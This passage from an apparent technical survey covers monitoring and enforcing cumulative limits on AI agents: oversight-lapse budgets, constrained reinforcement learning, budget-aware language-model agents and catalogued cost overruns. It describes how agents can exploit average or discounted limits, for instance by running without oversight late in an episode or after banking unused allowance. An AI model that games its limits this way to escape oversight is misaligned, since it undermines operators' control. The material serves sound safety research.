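| 7 | 2 to 3 | −4 to −2 |
| 8 | 3 | −2 |

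The formula is certain to be true of signal A after step 5, when the whole range is positive. It is certain to be false of signal B after step 7.

The algorithm divides the margins into two heaps, data structures that give quick access to their smallest or largest item, so that it doesn't have to sort the window again at every step. One heap holds the four largest margins, the smallest of which is the robustness, and the other holds the rest. When a step arrives, the algorithm adds its margin to the appropriate heap, discards the margin that has left the window, and moves margins between the heaps if the first no longer has four. For a window of w steps and a threshold of τ, the work per step grows with log τ + log(w − τ).

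Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on the grid-voltage limits. They modeled a small power grid with occasional short circuits and generated 100 traces of 60 seconds, in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. In one trace, two short circuits within the first 0.07 seconds used up the 1.6 milliseconds that the voltage was allowed to spend above 1.7 times its normal peak. The monitor detected this after 0.0754 seconds, so the simulation did not have to run the full minute. Without monitoring, all 100 simulations took 5,370 seconds.

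| Limit | Simulations that ended early | Simulation time | Monitoring time | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never above 2.0 | 90 | 2,916 s | 11 s | 2,443 s |
| time above 1.7 | 98 | 3,620 s | 129 s | 1,621 s |
| time above 1.4 | 99 | 3,699 s | 132 s | 1,538 s |
| time above 1.3 | 99 | 5,325 s | 198 s | −153 s |
| all four | 92 | 2,975 s | 200 s | 2,195 s |

The number of early endings is a poor measure of the time saved. A simulation counts as ending early even if it stops only milliseconds before its scheduled end, and the monitor usually can't confirm compliance sooner because a short spike could still break the limit. For the 1.3 threshold, monitoring took more time than it saved. Using two heaps still made monitoring much faster. A simpler version that recalculated the range each time took 58,600 seconds, or more than 16 hours, for all four limits.

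The second case study used a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that measures a diabetes patient's blood glucose and supplies insulin. Over 24 hours, glucose must be below 70 mg/dL less than 4% of the time, above 180 mg/dL less than 25% of the time, and between the two at least 70% of the time. On one simulated day, glucose was above 180 for three periods of 170, 130 and 80 minutes. The first two total 300 minutes, within the 360-minute limit. The monitor reported the breach at about 20:55, during the third period.

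Across 100 simulated days, checking all three requirements reduced simulation time from 11.6 to 10.1 seconds, but the monitoring took 92 seconds, far more than it saved. For a real patient, less than a second of computing per day would be negligible, since the device takes a reading only every five minutes.

A counter or queue is enough to monitor a limit on lapses in oversight. It takes less computation than this algorithm, and robustness adds almost nothing to the verdict there. The robustness range is useful when a signal can be nearer to or further from a threshold, such as a warehouse robot's distance from people when it may spend only ten minutes an hour within a metre of them.

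### Sums over data streams and logs

An operator with many agents may not want to write a separate program for every limit. General monitoring tools generate the counters and queues from a specification.

In stream-based languages, a specification defines new streams of values with equations. LOLA is an early example, and RTLola extends it to real time. A specification might take a stream of purchases as input, define a second stream as the sum of purchases over the last hour, and raise an alert when that sum exceeds 20 dollars. A monitor that updates the sum once a minute can store one subtotal per minute, however many purchases there are.

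A monitor that updates once a minute can miss overspending. Suppose an agent spends $15 at 10:00:30 and $10 at 11:00:15. It has spent $25 in less than an hour, but the check at 11:00 counts only the first purchase and the check at 11:01 counts only the second. Extending the window to 61 minutes fixes this, because every 60-minute interval then falls within some checked window. Checking at every purchase also works but requires storing each purchase.

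The other family of tools uses first-order temporal logic, whose formulas can apply to every agent or every customer. With operators for sums and counts, one formula can limit each agent's spending separately, even if new agents appear during the run. MonPoly checks time-stamped logs against specifications of this kind.

Felli and colleagues consider verdicts that take every possible continuation into account. If formulas can compare values at different steps, as "the new total is the old total plus the cost" does, no algorithm can give the correct verdict for every formula. A single cap on a total avoids this problem as long as amounts are never negative, because the total cannot come back down. Refunds can lower the total, so if the limit is 20 dollars of net spending when the session ends, a total of 22 dollars before then is only a current violation that a refund could still correct.

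### Bounds when records are missing

When records are missing, the monitor can still produce a useful count by keeping two totals, a lower one that counts only known lapses and an upper one that also counts all unknown time as lapses. If the lower total exceeds the limit, the agent has certainly broken it, and if the upper total is within the limit, the agent has certainly kept it so far. If only the upper total exceeds the limit, the monitor should report the result as unknown, and the specification's rule for unknown time decides what follows.

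If the log of the example session has no records for minutes 40 to 44, the two totals develop like this:

| Minute | Lower total | Upper total | Status under the six-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | kept so far |
| 43 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | kept so far |
| 44 | 3 minutes | 7 minutes | unknown |
| 60 | 3 minutes | 7 minutes | unknown |

Late records narrow the range. If one arrives at minute 50 and shows that oversight was on from minute 40 to 42, the upper total falls to five minutes and the session is certainly within the limit. If it shows a lapse for those two minutes, the lower total rises to five and the status stays unknown. For a sliding window, the monitor also needs to keep the unknown periods in the queue so that they drop out at the right time.

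Imprecise clocks widen the range in the same way. In *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties*, Grosen and colleagues adapt their monitor to events whose times are known only to a certain precision, and they mention extensions to delayed and incomplete observations. Their monitor checks timing rules but does not bound a sum.

Sometimes the software's design allows a tighter upper total. If the software limits each lapse to three minutes and keeps lapses at least 12 minutes apart, four missing minutes can contain at most three minutes of lapses. The upper total is then six minutes, and the session is within the limit. This holds only if the software was still enforcing its rules while the log was down. If a crash may have stopped both the logging and the enforcement, the monitor should count all four minutes.

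When records are missing, spending is harder to bound than time. A missing minute can contain at most one minute of lapses per agent, but a missing purchase could be any size. The operator can limit this uncertainty by numbering the purchase records and capping each purchase. If records 41 to 43 are missing and each purchase is capped at five dollars, the upper bound on total spending rises by 15 dollars.

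### Time left at the current rate

A monitor that reports only breaches gives no time to prevent them. A simple early warning divides the remaining budget by the recent rate of use:

$$\text{time left} = \frac{B-U}{r}$$

B is the budget, U the usage so far and r the usage per minute. If an agent has spent 12 of its 20 dollars and is spending 50 cents a minute, it has 16 minutes left.

This works well for steady spending but badly for lapses in oversight, which come in bursts. The table shows the forecasts for the example session, using the average since the start as r.

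| Minute | Remaining budget | Forecast at the average rate | Shortest possible time to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 minutes | 24 minutes, until minute 36 | 4 minutes |
| 26 | 3 minutes | 26 minutes, until minute 52 | 3 minutes |
| 40 | 3 minutes | 40 minutes, until minute 80 | 3 minutes |
| 42 | 1 minute | 8.4 minutes, until minute 50 | 1 minute |

At minute 40 the forecast is that the budget will outlast the session by 20 minutes, but the third lapse uses it up in three minutes. A lapse in progress consumes one minute of budget per minute, so r should be 1 until oversight returns. While oversight is on, the monitor can report both the forecast based on the average rate and the shortest time in which the budget could run out. The first helps in planning the rest of the session, and the second shows how quickly someone might have to respond.

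With a sliding window, the forecast also has to subtract old usage as it drops out. Suppose the limit is 20 dollars in any hour, and the agent spent 12 dollars in one purchase 55 minutes ago. It now starts spending 50 cents a minute. The simple formula again gives 16 minutes, but the large purchase leaves the window after five, so the agent reaches the limit only after 40 minutes. The monitor can find the correct time by going through the queue and calculating the total each time an old amount drops out.

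The warning threshold should depend on how long a response takes. If a person needs five minutes to restore oversight, a warning based on the shortest time in which the budget could run out has to come when five minutes of budget remain. With a six-minute budget, the first lapse would trigger the warning after one minute. An operator who finds that too early needs a faster response or a larger budget.

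## Training an agent to stay within a budget

A monitor's report that three minutes of the budget are left doesn't help an agent that has never learned to plan around that number. A developer can teach it to do so with reinforcement learning, by counting every step the agent spends in an unwanted state and training it to earn a high reward while keeping the total within the limit.

### A cost kept apart from the reward

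The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability that each action leads to each next situation. Every step k brings a reward r<sub>k</sub> and a cost c<sub>k</sub>, and a number d limits the total cost. The aim is to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k r_k\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c_k\Big] \le d$$

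The 𝔼 stands for the average over many episodes, or complete runs of the task. If each step in a risky state costs 1 and every other step costs 0, the total cost is the accumulated duration in risky states, measured in steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a single number, so the most common method combines the reward r and the constrained quantity c by training the agent on r − λc. The multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of c, and it is adjusted during training. Suppose an agent can take up to ten risky steps in an episode, with the most useful earning 10 points, the next 9, and so on down to 1. The agent takes the steps that earn more than the penalty. The limit is five risky steps, and after each round of training the penalty rises by half a point for every step over the limit.

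| Round | Price λ | Risky steps taken | Steps over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

This works because each further step is worth less than the one before. If every risky step were worth 5 points, the agent would take all ten when the penalty per step was below 5 and none when it was above 5. The penalty would then swing back and forth. Some methods dampen the swings by adjusting the penalty with a controller like those used for thermostats.

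At a penalty of exactly 5, the agent has no preference between taking ten risky steps and taking none. If it takes ten in half of its episodes and none in the rest, it meets the limit of five on average but exceeds it in half of its episodes.

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) saw something similar with a simulated double pendulum. Agents trained with a multiplier kept the cost low from some starting positions and concentrated on the task from others. They met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely.

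### Hazard zones and the limit of 25

Much of this research uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In a typical task, a robot has to reach a goal without staying in hazard zones. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that incurs a cost for every unit of time it spends in a hazard zone, so its total cost is its time in danger.

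The usual cost limit in Safety-Gymnasium is 25 per episode. *SGPC* (2026), which presents a new training method, keeps 25 as the default and adds stricter tests at 15 and 5. None of these limits is based on a judgment of how much risk is tolerable. In its Safety Gym experiments, *Sauté RL* sets the budget to the average cost of an agent that ignored costs.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to positive limits in general. They argue that using one mixes up the safety requirement with a setting that researchers tune to make training work, and that no number of collisions with people is acceptable. They accept positive limits for resources such as battery use and wear. This is much the same distinction as the one between event properties and cumulative constraints. A hazard zone can belong to either category, because a few seconds near a hot surface may be harmless but a few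 seconds in front of a moving truck are not.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a faster benchmark and compared seven methods for training agents to stay within a limit. Some tasks add 1 to a running total for each step the agent spends above a speed limit or outside a permitted area, so the total is a count of those steps. Other tasks add more as the robot goes deeper into a hazard, so the total is weighted. The researchers trained each agent for 500 million steps, usually ten times from different random starts. No method was best across all tasks, and learning safe behavior from camera images remained largely unsolved.

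The benchmark counts a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25, so a policy with a cost of 0 in half of the episodes and 49 in the other half would pass.

### Four kinds of limit

A developer who wants more than a good average can choose a stricter kind of limit.

| Kind of limit | What has to stay within d |
|---|---|
| Average | the mean total cost over all episodes |
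| Worst tail | the mean total cost over the worst episodes, for example the worst 10% |
| With probability one | the total cost of every episode |
| At every step | the running total at every moment of every episode |

The second kind uses a measure from finance called conditional value at risk. With a limit of 5, three agents show how the first three kinds differ:

| Total cost per episode | Average | Average of the worst 10% | Episodes over 5 |
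|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in half the episodes, 10 in the rest | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 in 99 episodes out of 100, 20 in the other | 3.17 | 4.7 | 1% |
| always 5 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

All three agents meet the average limit. The second also meets the tail limit because, even among the worst tenth of its episodes, the many that use little of the budget offset the rare one that uses a lot. Only the third meets the limit with probability one.

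Limiting the total cost at the end of a run is the same as limiting it at every step if costs are never negative, because the running total never falls. The two limits differ when the agent can earn budget back. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a car that can refuel on the way, where the cost is the fuel it burns. The car cannot run on fuel it will buy later, so the limit has to hold at every step.

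McMahan and Zhu prove that the best policy under a limit on the average can exceed a limit that must hold at every step, by an arbitrarily large amount. Lowering the limit on the average to compensate can give a policy that is far worse than necessary, or no policy at all.

An average limit of zero is a special case, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are zero with probability one. But Wagner and colleagues report that multipliers work badly with this limit, because a small multiplier leaves the agent unsafe, a large one makes it too cautious to do its task, and the result depends heavily on the settings.

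Some other methods cut the cost as fast as possible whenever the agent is over the limit. Wagner and colleagues show that this can also teach the agent the wrong behavior. In their example, a valuable situation offers one safe action and one costly one. Avoiding the situation reduces the cost fastest, so the agent never learns to enter it and act safely. An agent with database access might similarly learn to avoid the database instead of learning to read without writing. Their own method requires only a fixed fraction of the greatest possible cost reduction at each update, so the agent can still learn the safe action.

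### An agent that cannot see its usage

To use a budget well, an agent has to know how much of it is left. In *SCPO*, Mhamed and Gu (2023) illustrate this with an episode of ten steps and a budget of 5 units. The agent can be in a safe or a risky state, and each risky step uses 1 unit of the budget. The best plan is to spend five steps in the risky state and then leave. An agent that sees only its current state cannot follow this plan and has to guess when to leave, because the first risky step looks the same as the sixth.

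Suppose such an agent decides at random whether to spend each step in the risky state. The results depend on the probability it uses:

| Agent | Average number of risky steps | Episodes over 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its usage and leaves after five | 5 | 0% |
| Takes a risky step with probability 50% | 5 | 38% |
| Takes a risky step with probability 20% | 2 | 0.6% |
| Never takes a risky step | 0 | 0% |

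If the limit has to hold with probability one, the agent that guesses has to give up risky steps entirely.

State augmentation solves the problem by adding the usage so far, or the remaining budget, to what the agent observes. In the example, Mhamed and Gu count 20 situations with this addition, up from 2. They reduce this number by treating all usage above the limit alike, since the agent should behave the same way however far over the limit it is.

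A clock would also have been enough here, because the agent could leave after step five. It would not be enough if different routes used different amounts of the budget. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, two paths cross inside a hazard zone. Each path stays within the limit, but a robot that switches from one to the other at the crossing will exceed it, so the robot has to know which path it arrived by.

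### How Sauté RL works

*Sauté RL* turns a limited problem into an ordinary one in two steps. (The name comes from "safety augmented".) The first adds a balance z, which starts at the budget d and falls with each cost l:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma}$$

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later costs count for less. Dividing by γ expresses the balance in terms of the current step's costs. The researchers used γ = 1 in all their Sauté experiments, so the update is plain subtraction and z is the remaining budget.

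The second step changes the reward so that the agent loses by going below zero:

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

If n were infinite, any chance of a breach would make the expected loss infinite, so a policy with finite expected loss would stay within the limit with probability one. Training needs a finite n, but Sootla and colleagues prove that as n grows, the best achievable result approaches the best result under an infinite penalty.

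A finite penalty can still be worth risking. If a shortcut earns one extra point and leads to a breach once in a thousand tries, and the penalties after a breach add up to 200, the expected penalty is only 0.2 points, so the agent should take the shortcut. A total penalty of 10,000 would raise the expected penalty to 10 points and make the shortcut a bad choice, but very large penalties cause other problems. In tests on the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, while values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again. The researchers attribute the increase to numerical problems, since the task's ordinary rewards and costs were between zero and one per step.

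The method changes only the environment, so it works with existing training algorithms. The researchers combined it with five such algorithms and compared the results with those of multiplier methods and CPO, which builds the limit into each update.

| Task | Budget | With the balance and penalty | Multiplier methods and CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 30 | no test run over the limit | some runs over |
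| Robot arm avoiding a region | 10 | within the limit | within it on average only |
| Safety Gym robot | 20 | a few runs over | runs over fairly regularly |

On average, the multiplier methods and CPO did better than Sauté on the Safety Gym task because, in a few Sauté runs, the agent put safety ahead of the task. Limiting the worst tail failed on the robot arm and did reasonably well in Safety Gym, though a significant number of runs still exceeded the budget.

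These tests cannot establish that a policy keeps its limit with probability one. The researchers usually tested a policy on 100 runs, and 100 runs without a breach are still consistent with a breach rate of about 3%, by the same reasoning used earlier for harm-free hours of testing.

The researchers also removed each part in turn on the double pendulum. Without the penalty, the agent behaved like one with no limit. Without the balance, it stayed far below the budget and did its task much worse, as the random agent with a probability of 20% did in the ten-step example. On the single pendulum, removing the balance made little difference because every run started from nearly the same position, so usage at any given time was nearly the same across runs.

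One policy can work for several budgets, because the budget is the starting value of the balance. Agents trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, except that some runs went over budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept agents within budget more reliably.

### Why the remaining budget is enough

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, study agents whose total count of damage must stay within a limit with probability one. They prove that such an agent can act optimally using only its current situation and its remaining budget, without considering anything else that has happened in the episode.

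Their proof first adds the budget to the situation. Every policy for the original task then corresponds to a policy for the enlarged task with the same reward, and one keeps the limit exactly when the other does. In the enlarged task, the limit just forbids any damage when the budget is already zero. The expected number of such failures therefore has to be zero. This is an average limit of a familiar type, for which earlier work had shown that the current situation is all a policy needs. (For a sliding window, the agent would also need to know when old usage drops out.)

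Castellano and colleagues go on to calculate the smallest budget k\* with which the agent can still be sure of keeping the limit after taking action a in situation s:

$$k^*(s,a) = \max_{s'} \Big[ \text{damage on the way to } s' + \min_{a'} k^*(s',a') \Big]$$

The maximum covers every next situation s′ that can occur, however unlikely, and the minimum assumes that the agent then acts as safely as it can. An action is allowed if its k\* is no more than the remaining budget. Suppose a warehouse robot that enters an aisle will spend ten steps near people if someone is working there and none if the aisle is empty. Then k\* for entering is 10, and a robot with five steps left has to stay out, even if the aisle is empty 999 times in 1,000.

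### How hard the calculation is

McMahan and Zhu show that finding the best policy under a limit that must hold at every step is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in all cases. The knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry, is a special case. At each step the agent takes or leaves an item, whose value is the reward and whose weight counts toward the limit. With two or more limits, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard.

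The difficulty comes from the number of different totals an agent might reach. With 15 items of arbitrary weight, there can be 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, totals, and McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute. There are far fewer totals if each action uses a small whole number of units of the budget, as in the earlier calculation of the odds of staying within a budget. The hardness result therefore matters little for a single limit on steps or money. With several limits, however, the numbers of possible totals multiply, so three limits of 1,000 steps or calls each give about a billion combinations.

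When costs don't come in convenient units, McMahan and Zhu round each one down to a multiple of some small amount. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the budget, but it may go slightly over. When allowed to exceed the budget by 10%, the method handled 100 decisions in about two seconds. A developer who cannot accept any excess can start from a smaller budget, which gives up some reward.

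These results assume that the calculation can list every situation. Nobody can do this for a language-model agent, so its training has to rely on trial and error and gives no such guarantee.

### Budgets when luck matters

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) also rules out actions that the remaining budget cannot cover, but it uses the expected cost instead of the worst case. Its method, BCRL, first learns the lowest expected future cost Q(s, a) after each action, ignoring the reward. It then trains the agent to earn reward using only actions for which Q is no more than the budget δ, which makes a multiplier unnecessary.

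Subtracting the costs as they occur does not work here. Suppose the aisle is empty half the time, so the expected cost of entering is 5. A robot with a budget of 5 may enter. If it meets people, it still has a budget of 5 but faces a cost of 10, and no permitted action is left. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget as follows, leaving out discounting:

$$\delta' = V(s') + \delta - Q(s,a)$$

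V(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the new situation. The robot's new budget is 10 if it meets people and 0 if it doesn't, which averages 5. The paper proves that this rule keeps the expected cost within the limit, but the robot can still spend ten steps near people in half of its episodes. When a system like this reports a "remaining budget", it is worth checking whether that number limits the actual cost or can grow after bad luck.

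BCRL learns entirely from recorded data. Brahmanage and Kumar tested it on 38 tasks against four other methods that can also adapt to different budgets. For BCRL and three of those methods, the table gives the average normalized reward, followed by the average cost as a percentage of the limit.

| Tasks | BCRL | CAPS | CDT | LSPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Safety Gym tasks | 0.38, 57% | 0.36, 76% | 0.54, 106% | 0.34, 110% |
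| 8 Bullet Gym robot tasks | 0.58, 67% | 0.57, 86% | 0.68, 104% | 0.60, 101% |
| 9 simulated driving tasks | 0.69, 81% | 0.38, 54% | 0.42, 80% | 0.74, 124% |

Only BCRL and CAPS stayed within the limit on average in all three groups. BCRL earned more reward than CAPS, though only slightly more in the first two groups. The averages again hide wide variation. On one Safety Gym task, BCRL's average cost was 79% of the limit, with a spread of plus or minus 210%, so some runs must have gone far over.

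### Tasks without end

An agent that runs indefinitely has no final total, so its limit has to be on a long-run rate. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) adapts the balance to this case. If the limit is 10% of steps without oversight, its added variable z rises by 0.9 for each step with oversight off and falls by 0.1 for each step with it on, like the balance that monitors a share of elapsed time.

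An infinite penalty is unsuitable here, since z can go above zero after an early lapse and come back down later. Yu and colleagues instead charge the agent for increases in a function Φ of z and pay it for decreases:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1}), \qquad \Phi(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z \le 0 \\ \Lambda z^2/(2W) & 0 < z \le W \\ \Lambda (z - W/2) & z > W \end{cases}$$

Λ and W are constants. The penalty for one more step without oversight grows with the excess so far, up to a fixed maximum. The maximum keeps rewards in a range the learning algorithm can handle even if the excess becomes large. Over a whole run, the penalties and bonuses cancel except for Φ at the end, so the agent's total reward is its ordinary reward minus a penalty for the final excess.

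The paper proves that, with high probability, both the lost reward and the total excess over T steps grow no faster than roughly the square root of T. If a run lasts 100 times as long, the bound on the total excess grows about tenfold, and the bound on the excess per step falls to about a tenth. This guarantee is adequate for a limit on the average rate but not for a limit on the lifetime total, because the total excess may keep growing. The proof covers tasks with finitely many situations and actions.

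The function also doesn't limit how much unused allowance the agent can accumulate. After 1,000 steps with oversight on, z is −100, and the agent could run for 111 steps without oversight before any penalty applied. Limiting the length of such a run would require a separate balance that stops growing at a set maximum, as in a token bucket.

### Side effects of training on a budget

An agent trained this way tends to use the whole budget. The Sauté reward doesn't penalize risky steps within the limit, so the agent benefits from taking any risky step that earns reward while budget remains. In Castellano and colleagues' example, the best policy does damage exactly as often as the budget permits and then stops. A developer who doubles the budget to avoid false alarms may therefore double the exposure to harm. Adding a small penalty for every risky step, including those within the budget, gives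 the agent an incentive to use less of it.

Discounting can make a time limit ineffective because later steps count for less. Many methods weight the cost at step t by γ<sup>t</sup>, mainly to keep infinite sums finite. With γ = 0.99, ten risky steps that each cost 1 add up to 9.6 at the start of an episode but less than 0.5 after step 300. Under a discounted limit of 5, an agent could keep oversight on for its first 299 steps and then run without it forever, at a total cost of 4.95. Yu and colleagues also note that a limit on discounted cost does not necessarily limit the long-run average.

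Converting a total limit into a per-step limit can let an agent accumulate more cost than intended if the conversion assumes discounting. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a total limit d into a per-step limit of d(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If d is 25 and γ is 0.99, the limit is 0.25 per step. A steady cost at this rate has a discounted total of 25, but it adds up to 250 over 1,000 steps without discounting. For a limit on accumulated time, costs should therefore be undiscounted (γ = 1), even if rewards are discounted.

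The agent also breaks the limit while it is learning, as in the first four rounds of the multiplier example. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that *Sauté RL* does not address this. In a later paper, they start training with a strict budget and gradually raise it to the intended one, because smaller budgets had led to smaller bursts of cost. A controller lowers the budget again if costs get too high. This reduced violations during training, but the researchers think avoiding them completely is nearly impossible when the agent has to discover what is dangerous by trying it.

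These violations are harmless in a simulation, but the simulation must be realistic enough for what the agent learns to carry over to the real world. Learning from records also avoids them. Brahmanage and Kumar trained an agent on recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait, where trial and error would be unacceptable. The agent completed 88% of its voyages, compared with 73% for CAPS. It came too close to other ships slightly less often than the recorded ships did, but slightly more often than CAPS did.

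### Language-model agents

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test on language-model agents in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to carry out requests in simulated apps. Each agent had a budget of steps, tokens or calls to the apps, and its total and remaining budget appeared in the text it read at every turn.

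Even though the untrained models could see how much of their budget was left, they completed only 37% and 19% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps. Lamb and colleagues then trained them with different rewards, which differed mainly in how they treated an episode that went over budget. The last column shows how far each reward fell short of the best one at each budget in the share of tasks completed within budget, averaged over eight experiments.

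| Reward | Treatment of overspending | Average gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | two penalties, one based on how often the agent overspends and one on how much | 2.9 |
| Gate | no reward, even for success | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | a charge for all spending, from the first step | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | a penalty that grows smoothly beyond the limit | 3.8 |
| Gate-Neg | a reward of −1, even for success | 6.0 |
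| Trunc | the episode ends at the limit | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | a penalty that grows in proportion to the excess | 14.0 |

Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget more often than the other rewards. Under Gate, an agent that expects to fail gets zero whether or not it overspends, whereas under Gate-Neg it scores higher if it stays within the budget. That makes Gate-Neg the natural choice for a safety limit, although agents trained with it completed fewer tasks. No reward always kept agents within every budget, so important limits still need to be enforced.

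Trunc did worse than Gate even though both reward only success within the budget. Lamb and colleagues suggest that agents learn from the steps they take after overspending, and Trunc removes those steps. Developers who train in a simulation may therefore get better results if they let the agent exceed the budget there.

The researchers also warn against averaging across different budgets during training, because an agent can then exceed the tight budgets and compensate by staying well under the generous ones. An average limit has the same weakness. Two of their rewards avoid this by setting a separate penalty for each budget.

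Agents trained to stay within a budget adapted to budgets they had not seen in training and to a different set of tasks. They also made more calls per step than agents trained only to succeed, which made about one. With a budget of ten steps they made about 1.9 calls per step, and with 32 steps they made 1.5 or 1.6. This is sensible if the goal is to use fewer steps. But if the limit on steps is meant to limit risk, the agent has learned to take more risk per step, and the limit should count calls instead.

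Lamb and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open model, trained a separate version for each of several levels of effort, using rewards that drop at a threshold, and then combined the versions into one model.

Other work adds a balance to narrower tasks. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains an agent to answer questions with a limited number of web searches. Once the budget reaches zero, the agent can still reason and answer but cannot search. *SeqRoute* (2026) trains a program that chooses at each turn of a conversation between a small model and a larger one that costs ten times as much per token. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies the Sauté balance to unsafe content in a model's answer. It steers the text as the model writes it, without retraining.

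More capable models are not always better at judging their budgets. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five leading agents to estimate at each step how much more they would need to finish, and to give an alert when they were unlikely to finish within budget. The correlation between an agent's general ability and its awareness of its budget was only about 0.35. Training improved this awareness.

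These budgets all cover resources or unsafe text. Training an agent to stay within a budget of unsupervised time would be harder to justify. The agent could tell from its remaining budget when oversight was off, and rewarding it for finished tasks would train it to use that time. Pausing the agent whenever oversight lapses avoids this problem.

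## Stopping the agent before it exceeds the limit

Training makes an agent more likely to stay within its budget but doesn't guarantee it. A guarantee requires enforcement, in which software outside the agent blocks or changes actions to keep the agent within the limit. The software has to check each action before it runs. If it checks only afterward, it can only reduce the overshoot, which is the usage beyond the limit before the agent stops.

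### Checking afterwards and reserving beforehand

Suppose an agent may spend 20 dollars and has already spent 16. Each call to an outside service can cost up to three dollars but usually costs less. The simplest enforcement adds up the bill after every call and stops the agent once the total reaches 20 dollars. The alternative is to reserve the worst-case amount first:

1. Before a call, add its highest possible cost to the money already spent and to the reservations for calls still in progress.
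2. If the sum is more than the limit, refuse the call. Otherwise, reserve that highest cost.
3. When the bill arrives, replace the reservation with the actual cost, which returns the difference to the budget.

| Next call | Actual cost | Checking afterwards | Reserving beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1.00 | total $17.00 | 16 + 3 = 19, allowed; total $17.00 |
| Second | $2.50 | total $19.50 | 17 + 3 = 20, allowed; total $19.50 |
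| Third | $3.00 | total $22.50, stopped $2.50 over the limit | 19.50 + 3 = 22.50, refused |

If the total is checked after each call, an agent that makes one call at a time can overshoot the limit by almost the full cost of a call. If ten calls are in progress when the total is just under the limit, the overshoot can be almost ten times as large. Reserving prevents this but leaves 50 cents unspent here, and it would have blocked the third call even if that call had cost 40 cents.

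The same procedure works for time. If an agent has used five of its six minutes without oversight, it should not start a script that may run for two minutes. The software can set the worst case itself by cutting the script off after a minute, whereas most services offer no such cut-off for money. Ye and Tan point out that a language model's total token use is known only once a call has finished.

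### Sixty-three overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed budget overruns by agents built with 21 different software frameworks. The reports date from 2023 to April 2026. Khan selected popular GitHub projects that offered a budget setting or had a fault report about runaway costs. He then searched their fault reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Besides the 63 overruns, these include 28 cases in which a framework's developers acknowledged that it had no working budget limit, 14 requests for such a limit, and 5 unclear cases.

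Khan chose projects with known problems, so the catalogue cannot be used to estimate how often agents overspend, but it does show that the same failures recur in software written by different teams. The table covers all 110 entries.

| Failure type | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops, in which the agent repeats a step | 27 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 |
| Growing context, in which the agent sends more and more text with its calls | 13 |
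| Storage that multiplies costs | 13 |
| No working budget limit in the framework | 12 |
| Sub-agents that overspend together | 11 |
| Settings for the model provider that the framework silently drops | 6 |
| Images and other media that inflate costs | 6 |

These counts are rough. When a second person sorted the entries independently, agreement on the failure type was only moderate (0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

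One user lost about $2,150, the largest loss in the catalogue, and another lost $235 in four days. Developers often fixed a fault within a day or two of the report, but Khan found no case in which the fix came before a user had lost money.

Khan also tested existing tools on a retry loop from the catalogue, with a limit of two cents. Five tools exceeded the limit in all 30 of their runs. Three limited the number of rounds instead of the cost, and the other two added up the cost after each call. Khan's own program reserves the worst-case cost beforehand and never exceeded the limit. For a single agent, a four-line counter that used the same cost estimates did equally well.

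### Sub-agents that check at the same time

The simple counter fails when several sub-agents use it at once without coordination. In Khan's test, three sub-agents shared a limit of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, and the worst-case estimate was 31. Each sub-agent checked the balance, made its call and then recorded the cost. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so all three made their calls and spent 69 units in total.

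| Method | Limit | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, record afterwards | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Reserve 31 under a lock, then refund | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Split the budget equally in advance | 60 | none | 0 | 0 of 30 |
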